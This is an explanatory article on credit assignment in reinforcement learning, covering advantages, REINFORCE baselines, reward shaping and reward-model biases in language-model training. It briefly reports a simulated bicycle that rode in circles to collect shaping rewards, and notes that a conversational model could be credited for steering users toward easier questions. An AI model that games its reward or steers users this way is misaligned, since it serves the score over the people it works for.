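# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning: rewarding the input, the action or its consequences

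## What is the credit assignment problem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns by trial and error. The learner acts and receives a number as its reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the learner so that actions with good results become more likely. Nobody tells the learner what it should have done. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Go, steer balloons in the stratosphere and, more recently, write text.

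The credit assignment problem is to work out what earned a reward. The reward comes without an explanation, and often late. A chess program that wins after sixty moves receives one number for the whole game. The problem is then to determine which of those moves, if any, won the game, and how much the win owes to a weak opponent or to luck. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty as separating lucky outcomes from those caused by informed decisions.

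### A small example

Suppose a robot delivers one parcel a day across a river. Each morning its sensors register whether the weather is dry or wet. This is its **input**, which much of the literature calls the state. Its **action** is to take either the bridge or the tunnel. On the far side it gets a second input, whether it is on schedule or late, and takes a second action, choosing the front or back door of the customer's building. Both doors are always open, and neither affects when the parcel arrives. The **reward** is 1 for a parcel on time and 0 for a late one, and the robot receives it only at the door. A **trajectory** is one day's full sequence of inputs, actions and rewards.

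The robot's **policy** is the rule that assigns a probability to each action, given an input. At the start of training, it gives each route and each door a probability of one half. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights.

The **return** is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the trajectory. Writing r for the reward at each step, the return from step t is

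G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards are **discounted**. If γ is 1, they count in full. If γ is 0.9, an on-time delivery with a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step earlier, when the robot picks its route, and a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps later counts for only about 0.00003. The example below uses γ = 1.

Suppose the chances of arriving on time are these:

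| Weather | Bridge | Tunnel | Average under the coin-toss policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Wet | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The middle columns show the **action values**. Q(s,a) is the return expected from input s once the robot has taken action a, with the policy making all later choices. The last column shows the **values**, where V(s) is the return expected from the input before the action is known. The **advantage**, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average for that input. The tunnel's advantage is +0.2 in the wet and −0.1 in the dry, while the bridge's is −0.2 in the wet and +0.1 in the dry. The tunnel is therefore the right choice only in the wet, even though the robot delivers on time through the tunnel more often in the dry (0.7 against 0.6).

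The standard formal description of such a task is a **Markov decision process**. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that fixes the reward for each state and action, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. If the learner's input contains only part of the true state, the process is partially observable, and the policy has to use the history of what the learner has seen and done.

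The one-step case is called a **contextual bandit**. If the robot's day ends as soon as it chooses a route and receives its reward, each day has one input, one action and one reward. Today's route does not affect tomorrow's weather, so the return is just the reward.

### From Minsky to Sutton

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, asked how a learning machine should divide the credit for a success among the decisions that led to it. He observed that in chess or checkers, success is clearly defined, but a vast number of internal decisions lie behind every win. He thought that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit was sound only if the decisions were nearly independent of one another, and that machines with such independent decisions were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

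Minsky's cautionary example was a system by Friedberg that tried to learn to write computer programs of 64 instructions. After each success, the system reinforced each instruction in its position in the program. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took on the order of a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because an instruction achieves nothing by itself and credit for a working program can only go to groups of instructions that do a job together. He recommended breaking hard tasks into subgoals, each with its own signal of success, and training on problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

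Minsky's "internal decisions" could be moves in a game or parts inside a machine. Sutton's (1984) doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, treated the part of the problem that concerns time as a subject of its own. His supervisor, Andrew Barto, later explained that the problem would be simple if a learner faced a series of separate trials, each a single action followed by an evaluation of that action only. But actions have delayed as well as immediate consequences, and the feedback at any moment generally evaluates everything the learner has done so far.

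One of the test problems in this work was a cart that had to keep a pole balanced upright. The only feedback was a failure signal, which came when the pole tipped too far or the cart ran into the end of its track. One component of the system chose the pushes. A second, the adaptive critic, learned from the failure signals to evaluate the situation from moment to moment, so the first component could learn from these evaluations long before the next failure. *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (Sutton and Barto, 1987) credits Sutton with developing this critic for temporal credit assignment. The critic's method is a form of temporal-difference learning, in which each prediction is updated using the one that follows it. Sutton (1988) analysed this family of methods in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*.

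### Which cause, and which moment

The word "credit" covers two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the input, the action or chance was responsible for the reward, and the second is which moment in the sequence was responsible.

The definitions above are enough to separate the causes exactly, at least on paper. For any single action,

return = V(s) + A(s,a) + (return − Q(s,a)).

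On a wet morning when the robot takes the tunnel and arrives on time, the return of 1 splits into 0.4 that the policy would have expected in that weather, 0.2 for choosing the tunnel, and 0.4 for good luck. On a dry morning when the robot takes the bridge and is late, the return of 0 splits into 0.8 for the weather, 0.1 for the action and −0.9 for luck, so the bridge was a good choice even though the robot was late. In longer tasks the last term also includes the effects of the policy's later actions, so "luck" is an accurate name only when those actions make no difference. The learner starts without any of these figures and must estimate them from a record of ones and zeros. Much of the technical literature is about how to do this without an impossible number of trials.

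The same wet morning also shows the problem of deciding which action in a sequence deserves credit. The robot took two actions, the tunnel and, say, the front door. The return after each was 1, but only the tunnel contributed to it. Once the robot is on schedule, both doors have an action value of 1, so the advantage of either is zero. An algorithm that credits both actions with the full return will not go wrong in the long run, because the front and back doors receive equal credit on average. But it will learn more slowly, because the door's credit on any given day is noise, and a task with a hundred irrelevant choices has a lot of such noise.

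In a contextual bandit, each reward follows a single action, so the only question is how much of the reward that action caused. In a deterministic maze with a fixed starting point, the question is mostly which of the many actions along the way led to the reward. Most tasks of interest involve both questions, and the answers depend on each other, because an algorithm can't estimate the advantage of an early action without a way to relate it to a reward that came much later.

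Two related problems are also called credit assignment. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* defines structural credit assignment as dividing the credit for an action's outcome among the learner's components, such as the weights of a neural network. Multi-agent credit assignment divides a shared reward among several learners acting together.

### Agreement in words, disagreement in mathematics

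Pignatelli and colleagues collected six descriptions of the problem from papers published between 2019 and 2022. The descriptions differ little, and all of them restate Minsky's question. One refers to "the contribution of past actions on observed future outcomes", for example, and another to measuring an action's influence on future rewards.

Researchers disagree, however, about how to measure an action's contribution. The survey lists nine quantities in use, among them the action value and the advantage. To compare them, it defines an *assignment* as any function that takes a context, an action and a goal and returns a measure of the action's influence on that goal. The credit assignment problem is then to learn such a function from experience. This definition is useful for organizing the measures, but it leaves the choice of function open, and the survey explicitly does not prescribe what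 credit should be.

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) finds the same ambiguity in a measure that sounds more concrete, the expected difference in reward between the action taken and a reference action, starting from the same situation. This difference depends on the reference action and on the policy that makes the later choices. It equals the advantage when the reference action is drawn from the learner's own policy, but generally not when the reference is a fixed alternative.

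The robot's two actions on the wet morning show how far apart the measures can be:

| Measure | Tunnel, in the wet | Front door, when on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | 0.6 | 1 |
| Advantage | +0.2 | 0 |
| Expected difference from the other available action | +0.4 | 0 |
| Hindsight advantage, given that the parcel was on time | +0.33 | 0 |

The hindsight figure is calculated from the outcome. The policy takes the tunnel on half of wet days, but tunnel days make up three quarters of the wet days with an on-time delivery. The tunnel's credit on an on-time day is therefore (1 − 0.5/0.75) × 1, or 1/3. On late days the return is zero and so is the credit, so the average over all wet tunnel days is 0.2, the same as the ordinary advantage.

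The pointless choice of door has a higher action value than the choice that mattered. This does no harm if we only want to pick the best action for one input, since both doors have the same value, but it makes action value a poor answer to Minsky's question. Pignatelli and colleagues make a similar point with a task in which the first action alone determines the result. Every policy that gets the first action right is optimal, whatever it does afterwards, so we can know how to act optimally without knowing which actions were needed.

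Their survey also describes a trade-off that helps to explain why researchers have not settled on one measure of credit. A measure of causal influence would be reliable and would carry over to new goals, but it is hard to learn from a record of which events followed which. Action values are easier to learn, but they capture only a statistical association. So a claim that one method "assigns credit better" than another means little unless it specifies the measure.

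### The same terms for a language model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its policy is the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The input is at first the **prompt**, the text that the model receives from a user or a program. The output can be divided into actions of different sizes, and the size chosen determines which of the two questions is harder.

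If the action is the whole response, training is a contextual bandit problem, in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets a reward. The only credit assignment question left is how much of the reward is due to the response.

If the action is a single **token**, the same response becomes a long trajectory. The input starts as the prompt, and each new token is added to the end. When the reward comes from an exact check of the final answer, nearly all the randomness in the reward after an early token comes from the model's own later sampling. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, averaged about 23,000 tokens per response on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with one reward at the end of each response.

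If the action is a **turn**, the model writes a complete message or command, receives a response from outside, and continues. This is the usual view of an agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task. The environment now adds its own randomness, and the model's input shows only part of the environment's state. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If the whole attempt gets a single reward and it fails, a wrong command at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of sound commands after it.

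The reward can come from human preference, an automatic check (such as whether an answer matches the correct one or code passes its tests) or success at a task (such as completing a booking). A program can often verify the last two. Human preference is harder to use because training needs scores for far more responses than people could read.

A **reward model** is a second network, usually a language model modified to output a single number. Typically, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. Then, during reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response to a new prompt, and the reward model scores the prompt and response together. That score serves as the reward. OpenAI established this procedure for language models in 2022 with InstructGPT, whose training also used a critic, a learned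 model that estimates at each token how much reward to expect. The critic only helps to divide the reward that the reward model supplies, so it can't correct a wrong score.

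## Does a reward belong to the situation or to the action?

When a language model answers correctly, it may have chosen a good answer, or the question may have been easy. The standard way to tell these apart is to compare the reward with the policy's average reward on the same input, so that in expectation the action is credited only with its advantage.

### Why pooled success rates mislead

Suppose a model can answer a prompt carefully or hastily, and each whole answer is one action. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the action values are simply the success rates. The model receives 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones:

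| Prompts | Careful answers succeed | Hasty answers succeed | Careful answers given | Hasty answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 10 | 90 |
| Hard | 30% | 10% | 90 | 10 |

Careful answers do better on both kinds of prompt, but hasty answers succeed more often overall. Hasty answers succeed 73 times in 100 (72 times on easy prompts and once on a hard one), while careful answers succeed 36 times in 100 (9 on easy prompts and 27 on hard ones). Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because the model gives most of its hasty answers to easy prompts, which raises their pooled success rate. Someone who read only the pooled figures and made the model always hasty would lower its overall success rate from 54.5% to 45%, whereas making it always careful would raise the rate to 60%.

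Computing values and advantages removes the confusion. The policy is hasty on easy prompts 90% of the time, so V(easy) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81. Similarly, V(hard) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.28.

| Prompts | V(s) | Advantage of careful | Advantage of hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.81 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Hard | 0.28 | +0.02 | −0.18 |

Care now has a positive advantage in both rows. Its advantage is smaller on hard prompts, even though care adds 20 percentage points there and only 10 on easy prompts. The policy is already careful on most hard prompts, so V(hard) includes most of the benefit. An advantage compares an action with the policy's current average result, and it shrinks towards zero as the policy takes that action more often. This comparison is what is needed to improve the policy, but it is a poor measure of how much an action matters in general.

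### The REINFORCE update and its baseline

The simplest algorithm that puts this into practice is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It belongs to the policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's weights directly so as to raise the expected return. For each action in a trajectory, REINFORCE changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α · (G(t) − b(s)) · ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and ∇log π(a|s) is the gradient of its logarithm, the direction in which changing the weights increases that probability fastest. The step size α is a small number, G(t) is the return, and b(s) is the **baseline**. The action becomes more likely if the return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

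The baseline may be any function of the input, including zero, without changing the expected update. The proof takes one line. For a fixed input s, the baseline's average contribution is b(s) times the average of ∇log π(a|s) over the policy's actions, and

Σ π(a|s) · ∇log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π / π. The last step uses the fact that the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are. No change of weights can make every action more likely at once, so if every action gets the same reward, the updates cancel out on average.

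The easy prompts show the cancellation. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter for these prompts, the log-odds of a hasty answer. The gradient is +0.1 after a hasty answer and −0.9 after a careful one. Hasty answers are 90% of the total and careful ones 10%, so the average gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The same weighting protects REINFORCE from Simpson's paradox even without a baseline, because rare answers get larger pushes, which makes up for their rarity. The expected push is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.009 on easy prompts and −0.018 on hard prompts, so both push away from haste.

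What the baseline does change is the noise. The variance of a single push in the example is:

| Baseline | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| Average over all prompts (0.545) | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| V(s) | 0.009 | 0.011 |

With no baseline, the learner needs about 990 easy prompts before the standard error of its average push is as small as the expected push. With V(s) as the baseline, it needs about 115. The average reward over all prompts is a worse baseline than V(s), because it gives most answers to easy prompts a positive push and most answers to hard ones a negative push, whatever their style. On hard prompts, V(s) is slightly noisier than no baseline, and the constant with the least variance is 0.12. But across both kinds of prompt, V(s) cuts the variance to less than a quarter.

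In practice the learner has to estimate V(s), either with a critic or, as is common for language models, from the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. The estimate must not draw on the trial it will correct. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) points out that fitting a baseline to a batch of data and then using it on the same batch biases the update. A sufficiently flexible network could fit the batch perfectly, and subtracting its predictions would then leave no learning signal.

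### Baselines that depend on the action

Subtracting what the learner could predict from the input and the action together might help more than subtracting what it could predict from the input alone. The proof above doesn't cover this case, because a baseline that varies with the action can't be factored out of the sum. The algorithm therefore has to add a correction term, the gradient of the baseline's average over the policy's actions. Several research groups proposed such methods in 2017 and 2018 and reported that they learned considerably faster.

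Tucker and colleagues found that the gains came from something else. They divided the variance of the update into the parts due to the inputs, the choice of action, and what follows the action. A baseline that depends on the action can reduce only the part due to the choice of action, and an ordinary baseline usually removes most of that. In the example above, after the learner subtracts V(s), the choice between careful and hasty accounts for about 6% of the remaining variance on easy prompts and 20% on hard ones. The rest comes from chance in whether a given answer succeeds.

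Their results on a simulated walking robot were similar. With plain discounted returns, what happened after the action added so much noise that even a perfect action-dependent baseline would barely have helped. With a less noisy estimate of the return, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but the ones a network could learn did no better than a learned V(s).

Tucker and colleagues went through the published code to explain the earlier results. The code for one method, Q-Prop, rescaled the main term of the update but not the correction term, which biased the update. When they rescaled both, Q-Prop performed about as well as the standard algorithm it was meant to beat. Another group had reported that its baseline reduced variance by up to six orders of magnitude, but its comparison relied on a poorly trained value function, and an ordinary baseline achieved a comparable reduction.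 The biased versions performed best on some tasks, though this was not the benefit the papers had claimed. Making the value function more accurate, for instance by accounting for the time left in the task, brought larger gains. These results come from smooth control tasks, where a single action rarely matters much. The researchers suspected that action-dependent baselines could still be useful in tasks where one action can have drastic consequences, such as falling off a cliff.

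### Does credit assignment need a model of causes?

REINFORCE doesn't represent why a reward came. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on an online forum for AI alignment research, Abram Demski (2019) argued that such a method shouldn't be enough for learning to act. A system that learns to predict can move its predictions towards what actually happened, but a system that learns to act has no such direction, because the reward doesn't show which of its actions earned it or what the alternatives would have earned. Demski called this the "gradient gap" and concluded that learning to act takes two levels, one that learns to predict and another that uses the predictions to judge actions.

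Demski argued that even so-called model-free methods contain a model of some sort. For example, a critic predicts returns, and training in a simulator relies on the simulator. Splitting experience into separate episodes, such as single games of chess, means assuming that nothing done in one episode affects rewards in the next. A reader suggested dividing credit by Shapley values, which credit each member of a group according to how much worse the group would do without it. Demski replied that this also needs a model, to work out what would have happened without that member.

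Another commenter offered REINFORCE as a counterexample, because it learns to act at a single level and critics only make it more efficient. Demski at first disagreed, because the textbook version collects all the rewards up to the end of an episode and so depends on the episode's boundaries. The commenter then described a version without episodes, in which each reward reinforces every earlier action, with less weight for older actions. Demski called this a fixed and rather bad model, in which actions matter more the closer they are to the reward.

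He then considered a penalty that the learner can foresee but not avoid. It would make whatever the learner did beforehand less likely, even though that behavior didn't cause the penalty. Suppose that every answer to a hard prompt loses 1 point, whatever its style. The penalty alone moves the log-odds of haste by −0.9 after a hasty answer and by +0.1 after a careful one. Each update wrongly attributes the penalty to the style the model happened to use, and so makes the other style more likely. But the policy is careful nine times in ten, so the average change is 0.1 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

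The baseline proof covers this case, since subtracting an unavoidable penalty of 1 from the return has the same effect as using a baseline of 1. A random or delayed penalty also cancels, provided that its expected size is the same for every action the learner could have taken. However, the penalty adds noise. On hard prompts it makes the variance of each update about 7.5 times as large, and over a limited number of trials the policy can drift towards one style by chance. A critic that had learned to predict the penalty would remove the problem.

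Demski reached the same conclusion about the average and conceded the main point, that REINFORCE did close the gap. He wrote that its decaying weights were better understood as how much the learner cares about distant rewards than as a theory of causes. He called REINFORCE "a plausible counterexample" and later added a section on policy gradients to the essay. The section uses the example of a company that earns 100,000 in a quarter and doesn't know whether its chief executive deserves a bonus. The company can pay out a fraction of the profit anyway, because over many quarters the undeserved bonuses amount to noise and the incentive is still right.

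The errors cancel only if the learner meets the same situations repeatedly, a property called ergodicity, and Demski still doubted that real life repeats itself on any useful timescale. He said he did not know exactly which assumptions the mathematics needs. The proof holds for a single input, since it averages over the actions the policy might take. But a learner that meets an input once takes one action and gets one noisy update. It benefits from the average only if it meets that input again, or meets others similar enough for the same weights to work. Developers can usually arrange this in training, because they can run the same prompt or game many times. So the strong claim that learning to act is impossible without a model is wrong, but a model can greatly reduce the number of trials needed.

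### Separating skill from luck

In a task with several actions, the difference between the return and Q(s,a) mixes chance with the effects of whatever the policy did next. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, separated the two by treating the environment as a second player, which they called nature. After each action, nature makes a move of its own by choosing the next input s′, and this move has an advantage like any other:

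B(s,a,s′) = V(s′) − the average of V over the inputs that could have followed (s,a).

B is positive when the learner lands in a better situation than its action usually leads to. The whole return then divides exactly:

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ · [A(sₜ,aₜ) + γ·B(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)]

For a single step, the action's advantage plus γ times nature's advantage equals r + γV(s′) − V(s), because the average value of the possible next inputs is added once and subtracted once. When the steps are added up, the intermediate values also cancel, leaving the return minus the value of the first input.

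In the delivery robot's on-time trip through the tunnel on a wet morning, the 0.4 that counted as good luck becomes the credit for nature's move. If the choice of door had affected the delivery, that effect would appear as the door's own advantage rather than as luck on the road. Pan and Schölkopf illustrate this with a lottery in which two people pick numbers and one wins a million. Both picks had the same expected payoff, so neither has an advantage over the other, and the difference in result is due entirely to nature's move.

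Pan and Schölkopf turned the identity into a learning method. A network estimates V, A and B so that the terms add up to the returns in the data, under the constraints that A averages to zero over the policy's actions and B averages to zero over the inputs that could follow. Because the identity holds for any trajectory, the data can come from a different policy from the one being evaluated. But the constraint on B requires the probabilities of inputs that could have followed but didn't, so they had to train a second network to model them. Part of Demski's argument therefore still holds, because this method needs a model to separate luck from skill, even though REINFORCE can learn without one.

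They tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, some of which involve chance. In the games without chance, leaving out B made no difference, as the theory predicts, but leaving out both A and B gave significantly worse results. In the games with chance, the full method did best, followed by the version without B and then the version without either. These are small games, and the extra network adds computation and settings to tune. Ignoring both corrections may do little harm in games where each action has only a tiny effect, which they suggest is why doing so has often worked in the original Atari games.

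### When the learner brought the situation about

Subtracting V(s) denies the current action any credit for a good situation. An earlier action may still have earned it. The advantage of an action can be written as

A(s,a) = r + γ · (average V(s′)) − V(s),

so the value of the next input counts in favour of the action that led there. When the robot reaches the far bank on schedule, V is 1 and the choice of door earns nothing, but the tunnel has already had credit for making that situation more likely. The same value is a deduction for one action and a gain for the one before it. Only the value of the very first input goes to no action at all.

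The starting point of a trajectory therefore determines which situations count as given. If a language model's training consists of separate prompts, every prompt is a first input, and the model gets no credit for receiving an easy one. In a conversation, the model's reply influences what the user writes next. A good clarifying question can make the user's next request easier to satisfy, and deserves some credit for that. But if training adds up the rewards over the whole conversation, a reply that steers the user towards easier questions also gets credit, whether or not the developers want it to.

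### Rewards for states, actions and transitions

How an algorithm divides a reward is a separate matter from what the reward depends on in the first place. Researchers write reward functions in three forms:

| Form | Depends on | For the robot | For a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s) | The situation | 1 for being at the customer's door on time | 1 when the code in a project passes its tests |
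| R(s,a) | The situation and the action | A toll for taking the bridge | A reward model's score for a response to a prompt |
| R(s,a,s′) | The situation, the action and what followed | A bonus if the chosen route gets the robot across on schedule | A score that also counts the user's next message |

In an environment with fixed probabilities, averaging R(s,a,s′) over the possible next situations gives an R(s,a) with the same action values. A designer can turn R(s,a) into R(s) by including the last action in the situation. Even a reward for situations alone credits actions through the situations they lead to. The form of the reward matters more when a designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning, or when the environment changes.

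Adding extra rewards is called **shaping**, and it can go badly wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a simulated bicycle from 1998 that learned to ride in circles. Its designers had rewarded it for progress towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, so each lap earned more reward. According to teaching slides from Brown University (2024), the extra rewards around any closed loop should therefore add up to zero if later rewards count in full.

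Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general way to achieve this. The designer assigns each situation a number Φ(s), its **potential**, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The extra reward for a step is then

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory the intermediate potentials cancel, just as the values did in Pan and Schölkopf's identity. If the potential is zero at the end, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the learner does. Every action value at s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best and the advantages don't change. The potential has the same effect as a baseline, except that it enters through the reward.

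If the designer could set Φ equal to V, the delay in the robot's reward would disappear. On a wet morning, taking the tunnel and coming out on schedule would earn 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 at once, and coming out late would earn 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. These outcomes occur 60% and 40% of the time, so the tunnel's average immediate reward would be +0.2, which equals its advantage. The door would earn nothing. Designers don't know V in advance, so the potential is their guess at it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner with the potentials as its initial estimates of action value. A bad guess can slow learning without changing which policy is optimal, although a learner that stops before reaching the optimum may end up with a different policy.

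Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions, potential-based shaping is the only kind of extra reward that is sure to leave the optimal policy unchanged. For a single known task, some other changes to the reward also preserve the optimal policy, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all of them.

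Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations, but this freedom means that the demonstrations fit the true reward and all its shaped versions equally well. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) showed that the choice of version matters when the environment's dynamics change. A shaped reward written as R(s,a) includes the potential of the state the action led to in the original environment. If the action starts leading to a different state, the extra terms no longer cancel, and the optimal policy can change.

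The extreme case is using the advantage itself as the reward. Suppose an engineer gives the robot +0.2 for taking the tunnel in the wet and −0.2 for taking the bridge. This trains the right habit immediately. If the tunnel later starts to flood, these rewards still favour it, whereas a reward of 1 for arriving on time would lead a retrained robot to take the bridge. A human rating of a response can have the same weakness when it includes the rater's forecast of what the response will lead to, because the forecast stays in the score after circumstances change.

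Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that yields the optimal policy under all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state. They also proved that, under a technical condition on the training environment, a state-only reward that yields the optimal policy in that environment will do so under all dynamics. In their experiments, they learned a reward in one environment and then used it to train a new policy in another that responded differently to actions. State-only rewards produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored the shaping problem failed.

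The guarantee requires that the true reward depend only on states, an assumption that *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) also notes. If an action has a cost, such as a toll for crossing the bridge, a reward computed only from where the robot ends up omits that cost, and the robot will pay the toll whenever the bridge is even slightly faster.

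## How does language-model training tell a good response from an easy prompt?

When a language model's action is a whole response, developers can separate the response's effect on the reward from the prompt's at two stages of training. They can train the reward model on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and they can subtract the prompt's average reward from each response's reward when they update the policy.

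### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

The most common way to train a reward model on human preferences uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x,y). The probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If y₁ is the response that people chose, the training loss is −log σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)). The loss falls as the score of y₁ rises relative to that of y₂. Scores of 3 for y₁ and 1 for y₂, for example, imply an 88% chance that people prefer y₁.

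Now add 10 to every score for this prompt. The scores become 13 and 11, but the gap is still 2, so the predicted preference and the loss stay the same. This works for any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

[r(x,y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x,y₂) + c(x)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂).

The comparisons therefore give no information about c(x), and two reward models that agree on every comparison can have values of c(x) that differ by any amount. A response that scores 13 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 4 on another.

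The offset has no effect when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt. It does matter when a developer keeps the highest-scoring responses from a whole dataset, or accepts every response above a fixed score. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested selection from a whole dataset, using six reward models and 378 prompts from HelpSteer, where people rated four responses per prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the top-scoring 30% of all responses gave an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. Removing the offset, by subtracting from each response's score the average score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt, lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for every model.

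So in practice the offset isn't arbitrary. Even for the three of the six models trained only on pairs, the offsets carried information about which prompts had received good responses. But much of the variation in the offsets was absent from people's ratings. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores and almost none of the variance in the human ratings. For five of the six models, a score threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

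Training on ratings instead of comparisons can fix the offset, because the loss then penalises a reward model whose average score for a prompt differs from the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without this penalty. Of the larger models, the one trained with the penalty selected responses rated 0.12 points higher, although it was slightly worse at ranking responses to the same prompt (75.3% of pairs correct against 76.1%). Standard benchmarks for reward models measure only this ranking, so they would have scored the model without the penalty higher.

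Prompts differ in more than their offsets. *InfAlign* (2024) compared a reward model's scores for many responses to the same prompt with the responses' ranks, and found that the relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. The same gap in score can therefore separate a typical response to one prompt from an excellent one, but two ordinary responses to another.

### Scores that ignore the prompt

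The Bradley-Terry loss also allows the opposite fault, in which a reward model credits a response for its length, style or tone whatever the user asked. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that training doesn't prevent this because a preference dataset rarely contains the same pair of responses under two different prompts. If people usually chose the longer response, a reward model can reduce its loss by favouring length, and the data doesn't force it to use the prompt.

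They split the gap between two responses' scores into a part that depends on the prompt and a prompt-blind part, which they call the prompt-free reward. The prompt-blind gap d is the number that satisfies

average over prompts of σ(gap under that prompt − d) = ½.

Subtracting d leaves only the part of the score difference that depends on the prompt. Suppose a long answer outscores a short one by 3 points when the user asks for a full explanation, and by 1 point when the user asks for a single sentence. If the two prompts are equally likely, d is the average difference, 2. Subtracting it leaves +1 for the first prompt, which favors the long answer, and −1 for the second, which favors the short one. Without the subtraction, the general preference for length outweighs the −1, and the long answer wins both times.

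The left side of the equation falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search finds d without a second reward model. The average must give more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced both responses, so Mao and colleagues sample prompts from the dataset and weight each one by the probability that a language model would write those two responses to it.

During training, the method updates the reward model on pairs with a small prompt-blind gap in favour of the chosen response. It puts the other pairs back for later because the model already favours their chosen responses for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and more training on them could strengthen that bias.

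The first experiment used a small model and a dataset in which people had chosen the longer response in 80% of pairs. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, from 50.6% to 55.8%. The second experiment added copies of half the pairs, with a request for a very short or very long response in each copied prompt and the preference reversed to match the request. A model that used the prompt could learn from both versions of a pair. With ordinary training, adding the altered copies lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 46.4%. The method reached 51.6% when trained on the same mixture.

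The gains were larger with 300,000 pairs from ordinary preference data:

| Reward model | Ordinary training | RRM | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

RRM is an earlier method that adds artificial pairs to the training data. The better reward models also chose better responses. When the reward model picked one of 32 responses that a policy wrote to each prompt, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 35.8% with ordinary reward-model training to 44.7%. But the newer method assumes that a score is the sum of its two parts, and the researchers consider the split too inaccurate to use the prompt-related part alone as a reward.

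In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder network to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. If the reconstruction is poor, the response probably has little to do with the prompt. They added the reconstruction error to the reward model's training loss, and the RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model rose from 83.22% to 86.83%.

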